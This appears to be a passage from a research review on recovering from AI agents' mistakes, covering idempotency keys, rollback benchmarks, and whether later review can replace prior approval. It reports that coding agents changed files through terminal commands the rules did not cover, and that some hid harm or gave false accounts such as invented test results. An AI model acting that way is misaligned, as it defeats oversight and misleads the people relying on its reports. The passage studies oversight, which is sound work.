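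SagaLLM checks results with separate agents that see only a small part of the task, because Chang and Geng argue that language models can't reliably check their own work. They partly base this on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which seems like a stretch, but they also have more direct evidence. In a March 2025 experiment, Claude 3.7 had to revise a family's Thanksgiving plans after a flight delay. Its new schedule left the oven unattended, cut an hour's drive to 30 minutes and moved dinner past the deadline, although the prompt ruled out all of these. GPT-o1 followed the stated constraints but added 30 minutes to a drive because of possible traffic.

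This experiment supports using separate checks on plans, but it doesn't show whether a model can determine if a refund went through. Atomix records whether each compensating step succeeded, without relying on a model's judgment, and reports any failures to a person.

### A charge whose reply gets lost

Sagas work well when a failed step had no effect. They don't help when a charge succeeds but its reply gets lost, so the agent retries and can charge the customer twice. An idempotency key prevents the second charge if the company's software creates the key before the first attempt and sends the same key with every retry.

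| Step | Without a key | With a key |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests the charge | 1,200 dollars leave the customer's account | 1,200 dollars leave the account, and the payment service stores the key with the result |
| The connection drops | The agent sees a timeout | The agent sees a timeout |
| The agent tries again | Another 1,200 dollars leave the account | The service recognises the key and returns the stored result without charging again |

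*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) computes the idempotency key from the task, the tool's name and the arguments. If the model words an argument slightly differently when it retries, the key changes and the customer pays twice. The service also ignores the second charge as a repeat when a customer really wants two identical subscriptions. For a subscription renewal, a key based on the customer and the renewal period would probably be safer.

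UndoBench measures how well agents recover from faults. Each trial has a normal run and a run with a fault, both with the same starting conditions. Comparing the two separates agents that can't do the task from agents that can't recover. In the main study, the fault was always a lost reply after a successful change. It covered 12 tasks and two small, older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, with 2,880 pairs of runs.

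The agents completed the task in 2,406 of the 2,880 normal runs (83.5%). In 1,124 of those 2,406 cases (46.7%), they also completed it correctly in the paired run with a fault. The 46.7% combines results from three recovery methods.

| Method | Recovered, when the agent could do the task | Duplicate effects, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Retry up to three times | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Retry with idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% |
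| Keep a local record of calls, with no way to query the service | 43.9% | 51.7% |

Keys made only a modest difference overall because only 3 of the 12 simulated services supported them, and with just 12 tasks the difference wasn't statistically significant. Where a service did support keys, they worked very well, raising recovery from 40% to 100% on a subscription renewal like the one in this example and from 65% to 100% on a wire transfer. On a contract renewal in a customer database that didn't support keys, recovery stayed at zero.

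Sah and colleagues then repeated the tests with two newer models.

| Model | Completed without a fault | Recovered with plain retries | Recovered with keys | Duplicates with plain retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 33.3% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The newer models did no better than the old ones. This would make sense if the software around the model repeats the call automatically, because the model's judgement would then hardly matter. When the researchers made all 12 services honour keys in a further test, recovery rose to 97.2%, with no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures occurred before the model called any tool. For a company that wants to avoid double charges, the payment service therefore probably matters more than the choice of model.

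Keys don't help with every kind of interruption. When the fault came before any change, plain retries recovered 78.4% of the newer models' runs and caused no duplicates in tasks the agents could otherwise do. When the fault came partway through a multi-part change, neither plain retries nor keys recovered any run on the four tasks tested. Checking the service's state before retrying worked in 25.9% of these runs, all on one task where the agent could see what had already happened and finish the rest.

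Checking first also scored well when replies were lost. In the payment tasks, the agent couldn't see whether the charge had gone through, so it stopped without retrying. UndoBench counted every one of these runs as a success. But the charge had gone through in all of them. If the request had been lost on the way to the payment service, stopping would have left the customer without a renewal.

### Eight anomalies and four limits

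Trofimov and Novikov describe the lost reply as one of eight ways the outside world can end up inconsistent with what a task was supposed to do. Their model separates what happened from what the agent's software observed.

| Anomaly | In the renewal | What would help prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A retry charges the customer twice | A key that identifies the charge |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes an unconfirmed charge succeeded, and the company never gets paid | A way to look up the outcome |
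| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a charge without knowing whether it happened | A refund that first checks for the charge |
| Uncompensated residue | The company abandons the renewal but keeps the money | A working refund, or staging |
| Premature effect | The email goes out before a manager has approved the price, and the manager refuses | A quote, trial run or temporary hold |
| Contaminated work | The email quotes an invoice from an alternative plan that the agent later cancels | A record of which effects depend on which |
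| Conflicting effects | Two agents change the plan at once, and the last request wins | Something that puts the changes in order |
| Phantom compensation | The customer cancels a rival service after reading the email, and the company then reverses the renewal | Control over who sees an effect, and when |

The eight anomalies don't cover an agent that renews the wrong customer's subscription because its plan was wrong, since every effect still matches the plan.

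Software around the agent can prevent some of these anomalies, but Trofimov and Novikov argue that it faces four limits if the services it uses accept calls and offer nothing more:

- If the service has no way to establish what happened after a lost reply, every decision is a gamble. Retrying may charge twice, carrying on may leave the company unpaid, refunding may give money away, and giving up may leave a charge in place. Waiting is safe but never finishes the task.
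- If two agents make conflicting changes that nobody can undo, no general method can repair the result. Something has to put the changes in order beforehand.
- Once an outsider has reacted to an action, compensating for the action doesn't reverse the reaction.
- Irreversible effects at several services can't be made to happen all together or not at all. The services themselves would have to support a preparation step before the final one.

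They derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work. Atomix's problem with two emails is an example of the last of these limits. None of the six systems they compare, including Atomix and Cordon, covers all eight anomalies or controls how outsiders react.

The hints in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) don't yet have a field for an idempotency key or a way to look up the outcome of a call. A revision in November 2025 added experimental "tasks", which give the agent a reference number it can use to check on a long operation later, but the reply containing that number can get lost too. Individual services can still offer keys or refunds through their own tools, so the developer of the renewal agent would have to check each service separately.

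### How rarely research covers rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions or unfinished tasks between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 of the 435 (about 6%) offered a way to roll back decisions based on it. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information was corrupted, or what resources it required.

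Ding and colleagues call their counts scoping estimates, not a census. But they searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so they probably didn't just look in the wrong places. The review also covers more than systems that charge cards or send emails, and some of the works had no reason to include rollback. The lack of recovery figures is harder to justify, because without them a company can't tell whether an advertised undo feature will work when needed.

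## Can review after the fact replace approval beforehand?

If a person has to approve every action, the agent spends much of its time waiting. With tools for undoing actions, the agent could instead act first, and a person could later check the results and repair whatever went wrong. *GoEX* (2024), an early design for software that carries out a model's actions, calls this "post-facto validation". The person judges the outcome instead of the steps that led to it. An undo function limits the risk where actions can be reversed, and restrictions on the damage an action can do limit it elsewhere.

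The argument for working this way has six premises:

1. Every consequential effect passes through software that can check and record it.
2. The rules cover the harms that matter.
3. The record is complete and true.
4. Someone notices the fault.
5. They notice it while the action can still be undone or offset.
6. Recovery costs little compared with the harm.

If all six conditions hold, faults do little lasting damage, and approval beforehand mostly adds delay. Both approval and later review need sound rules and software that the agent can't bypass, because an agent with a second route to the payment service can avoid either check. The choice between approval and review therefore depends mainly on how well people can detect faults and recover from them.

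### Routes, rules and records

Agents can often act in ways that the controls don't cover. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the rules applied to the agent's built-in file tools but not to the commands it ran in a terminal. A reviewer who looked only at calls to the built-in tools would have missed the changes those commands made.

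The best reply is to put the control where the effect happens. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back every change an agent makes to files, whichever command made it, until the user accepts it. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes stayed on hold, so the user could still reject them. This is a compromise between approval and later review, because the agent works without interruption but the user decides before anything becomes permanent. It can't hold back a charge at another company's payment service.

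*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) points out that a reviewer can check afterwards whether a charge stayed under its limit, but not whether the action matched what the user had in mind. The user's later opinion is only a rough guide to that, because it depends partly on how things turned out. For example, if a customer never complains about being put on an annual plan, a reviewer may conclude that the employee using the agent wanted that plan. But a reviewer can recognise a harm that nobody wrote a rule for, and can see the actual result, while an approver sees only a proposal.

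A rule can also work correctly and still leave someone worse off. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, a user's agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands her full bank history and biometric identification. A monitor stops the process, which protects her data but costs her the deposit. A person could have negotiated or decided to accept the demand. Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching the compensating action to the permission, so that an agent allowed to make a payment also has the means to reverse it. But reversing a payment requires the recipient's cooperation, and this deposit was non-refundable.

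Reviewers cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete, and they often start from the agent's summary, which is even weaker evidence. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a similar failure in a personal assistant system. A logging bug put an error page into the material a model was summarising. The model turned it into an industry analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest. Reviewers can protect themselves by checking the payment provider's list of charges or the database itself, but they may have nothing comparable to check when the agent's output is a piece of writing.

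### How well reviewers find faults

People miss many faults when nothing draws attention to them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

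Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. More skilled programmers did better, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after one whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that reviewers are less likely to catch a fault when they have just seen good work.

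Long traces are also hard to review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, and none of them found the correct answer.

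The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the agent's answer | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

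The new interface made people faster but hardly more accurate, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. The green check marks may have contributed to that confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark.

Models have trouble with long traces too. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 11 to 22 percentage points worse at finding the first error in the longest quarter of runs, although a Gemini model stayed fairly stable when it could reason before answering. All six methods tested on the 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) were worse at finding the source of the failure than they were on an older benchmark. The older benchmark also has different tasks, so length may not be the only cause. Newer models will probably do better, and a company can run a model on every trace.

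Requiring approval for everything beforehand can also fail, because approvers get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a person reviewing 125 coding actions, many chosen to be difficult. The simulated reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly and became less reliable with each further request. The share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 42% when the system sent 64% of actions for approval to 57% when it sent every action. The simulation shows how asking for more approvals can make a system less safe, but the percentages mean little because the result follows from the assumption about fatigue and no real reviewers took part.

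Review after the fact doesn't hold up the agent, so reviewers can concentrate on the riskiest runs and spend ten minutes on one of them. Approvers could spend that long only if the agent stopped and waited.

### How long faults go unnoticed

Noticing a fault helps only if there is still time to correct it. In the public reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, users noticed it immediately in 83% of cases, later in 10% and never in 8%. These figures are probably too optimistic for agents in general, because harm such as a wiped drive is hard to overlook and people don't usually report harm they haven't noticed.

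Wu looked only at faults that stayed hidden at first. The assistant system ran about 40 scheduled jobs, and in eight weeks it had 22 such faults, which went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. It had more than 4,000 software tests and 827 automated checks, but most of them showed no problem during most of the incidents. A person reading the system's output found about 70% of the faults. The study covers one person's system, and because it includes only hidden faults, it can't measure how common they are. Still, the incidents show that a company can't treat the absence of alerts as evidence that nothing went wrong.

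*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reviewed 36 public incidents involving AI agents and other AI systems. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert went off. The 13 incidents that concerned safety or compliance took a median of 72 hours to detect, longer than Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions. In the renewal, the customer complained after two months, when the company could probably still refund her but might no longer offer her old plan.

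A company can extend the recovery window by keeping old copies for longer. It can also detect faults sooner by comparing its charges with the payment provider's list every night, which should reveal a double charge within a day. It is much harder to automatically detect a correctly recorded charge that the customer never wanted, and the customer may be the only one who can notice the mistake.

### What faults and recovery cost

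Recovery is often difficult or impossible. Among the reports whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% described harm that was at least partly permanent, 29% described harm that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% described harm that was easy to repair. People are more likely to report disasters, so the true share of permanent harm may be lower. A company shouldn't assume that its recovery tools work, since the agents in UndoBench's main study recovered from a lost reply less than half the time, even on tasks they could otherwise do.

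Recovery doesn't have to be free, though. It only has to cost less than the harm it prevents. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is faulty, $L$ the loss if nobody corrects it, $d$ the probability that someone notices in time, $r$ the share of the loss that recovery then saves, and $c$ the cost of recovery. A fault that someone notices in time costs $L(1-r)+c$, and any other fault costs $L$. The expected loss per action is therefore

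$$p\bigl[d\,(L(1-r)+c) + (1-d)\,L\bigr] = pL(1-rd) + pdc$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one action in 500 is faulty ($p = 0.002$) and that an uncorrected fault costs 50,000 dollars. When recovery is possible, it costs 500 dollars and saves 90% of the loss.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable, noticed in time 60% of the time | 100 × (1 − 0.54) + 0.60 | About 47 dollars |
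| Recoverable, noticed in time 95% of the time | 100 × (1 − 0.855) + 0.95 | About 15 dollars |
| Nothing recoverable, and nobody attempts recovery | 100 × (1 − 0) | 100 dollars, however good detection is |

The cost of recovery hardly matters here because it adds less than a dollar in either case. Better detection cuts the loss by two thirds, but only when some of the loss can be recovered.

Approval beforehand prevents the loss altogether when it succeeds. If an approver stops a share $q$ of the faults, the expected loss is $pL(1-q)$. If approvers caught 39% of faults, the rate at which Dissanayake's participants fixed silent defects, the expected loss would be 61 dollars. That is worse than later review with 60% detection if the harm is recoverable, but much better than later review if it isn't. These figures leave out the reviewers' pay and the cost of making the agent wait.

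The formula also simplifies in ways that favour later review. It treats recovery and detection as separate, although people can usually recover less the longer a fault goes unnoticed. And it gives an average, which hides the risk that an agent will make the same mistake for hundreds of customers before anyone reviews its actions.

### Irreversible calls in long runs

If irreversible actions were rare enough, a company might be willing to let agents take them without approval. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy estimated that only 0.8% of calls were irreversible. But a long run contains many calls. If each call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the probability of at least one in a run of 200 calls would be

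$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{200} \approx 0.80$$

The real figure could be very different, because calls in the same run aren't independent. An agent sending renewal notices may send dozens of emails in one run, while one testing code may send none. For example, if a tenth of 200-call runs contained 16 irreversible calls each and the rest contained none, the overall share would still be 0.8%, but only 10% of runs would contain an irreversible call. Anthropic couldn't group its calls into runs, so its data can't show how irreversible calls are distributed across them. A company can count the irreversible calls per run in its own traces. If they are concentrated in a few kinds of task, it can require approval for only those tasks.

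### Whether an undo button makes people careless

The illustration keeps the probability of a fault fixed, but a good undo function might raise it. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that if recovery becomes easy and reliable, developers will put less work into checking an agent's actions beforehand. They present this as a hypothesis and have no measurements. In the illustration, faults would have to become three times as common to cancel out the benefit of raising detection from 60% to 95%.

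There is some evidence from other settings. In *UndoPort* (2023), people collecting coins in a virtual environment made more errors and travelled further when they could jump back to an earlier position, but there was no significant difference in time. The researchers suggest that people took less care to avoid wrong turns because going back was so easy. In *Just Undo It* (2024), people building things together in virtual reality felt more successful when they had an undo function, but didn't necessarily do better. Some said they were willing to take risks.

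Older research looked at the opposite case, in which each step takes more effort. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, tested the prediction that people plan more under this condition. In puzzle experiments of this kind, people switched from trying things out to planning ahead when a move took several keystrokes instead of one.

Undo probably makes people somewhat less careful. That can be sensible when a mistake wastes only a few seconds and undo always works. It becomes dangerous when people are no more careful with actions that undo doesn't cover. For example, an employee who can restore a customer's plan with one click may not consider that this won't recall an email that has already been sent.

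### An interface that marks what can't be undone

One way to prevent this mistake is to show people the limits of undo. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. For each item in a task, it shows the value the user wants, anything that must stay the same, and what the application currently displays. A separate call to the same model, without access to the agent's conversation, checks the result using fresh screenshots, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own report.

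TaskVM marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. If the user asks for a rollback, a preview lists the steps that TaskVM would restore or replay and flags any effects it can't offset automatically. Items that can't be restored appear locked, with a badge that explains why. For the renewal, the preview might offer to restore the old plan and send the customer a correction, but show the payment as locked because TaskVM treats a settled payment as irreversible. That label could discourage an employee from making a refund that the payment service would allow, so the badges are useful only if the actions are classified well.

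In a study with 37 people, each participant used both TaskVM and a chat interface, with the same recorded agent actions in both.

| | TaskVM | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent, from 1 to 7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Sense of control over recovery, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| People who used rollback | 11 | 2 |
| Correct answers about what had happened | 85% | 73% |
| Interventions that had achieved the right result by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |

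The differences in trust and sense of control were statistically significant, but the difference in correct answers was not, and only eight people answered such questions for both interfaces. People trusted the agent more even though it had done exactly the same things, and there is no firm evidence that they understood its actions better. The study also tested the interface as a whole, so it can't show whether the badges stopped anyone from relying on an undo that didn't exist. To test that, a study would have to include irreversible mistakes and compare versions with and without the badges.

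### Three positions on prior approval

Some researchers would decide which actions need prior approval by their type. Waghmare and Sufi's software asks a person to approve any action that is compensable or harder to reverse. Bhatia and Neuman argue that reversibility should be the main factor in how confident a system must be before it acts, because reversibility determines whether a mistake can be remedied.

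The illustration supports requiring prior approval for actions that are both irreversible and serious, since later review can't reduce the loss. It doesn't support requiring approval for every action in the higher classes, which would mean more than one request per harmless run on existing benchmarks. For the renewal, the company could review the plan change afterwards, and probably also a refundable charge that matches the official price. A routine confirmation from a fixed template could go to the address on file without anyone's approval. An email written by the agent would need a person's approval if a mistake in it could do real harm.

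Others put more weight on being able to intervene during a run. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that besides allowing or refusing an action, a control system should be able to pause the run, refer a decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the arguments of a call, postpone an action until a condition is met, or roll back an effect. If the renewal agent tried to charge 1,450 dollars for a 1,200-dollar plan, the system could correct the amount and let the work continue. Tallam tested the component that makes these decisions, but not the full system with live agents.

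Many experienced users of Claude Code already seem to work this way, since they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Interruption suits a long programming task that gradually goes off course, because a person has time to notice. It is a poor safeguard against a single charge or email, which is finished before anyone can react unless software delays it.

The most restrictive position is that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face and three colleagues argued for this in a 2025 paper, on the grounds that the risks to people increase as users hand over more control. Their position rules out an agent that no person can stop or correct, but it leaves open which actions need approval beforehand.

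Review after the fact also depends on people being able to oversee agents well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People who leave the work to a machine get less practice at it, lose track of what is going on, and start to approve requests without reading them. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, and research on agents is still at an early stage. If they are right, the problem affects later review as much as prior approval, because an employee who hasn't handled a renewal herself for two years may not recognise a bad one at either stage.

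Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to add deliberate pauses and help overseers understand again what the agent is doing. They want the companies that use agents to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep their skills in practice. These measures take staff time, which reduces the savings that made the agent attractive. A company could find out whether the measures are worth it by occasionally giving its reviewers renewals with known faults and counting how many they catch. It could then replace the invented 60% and 95% with a measured detection rate.
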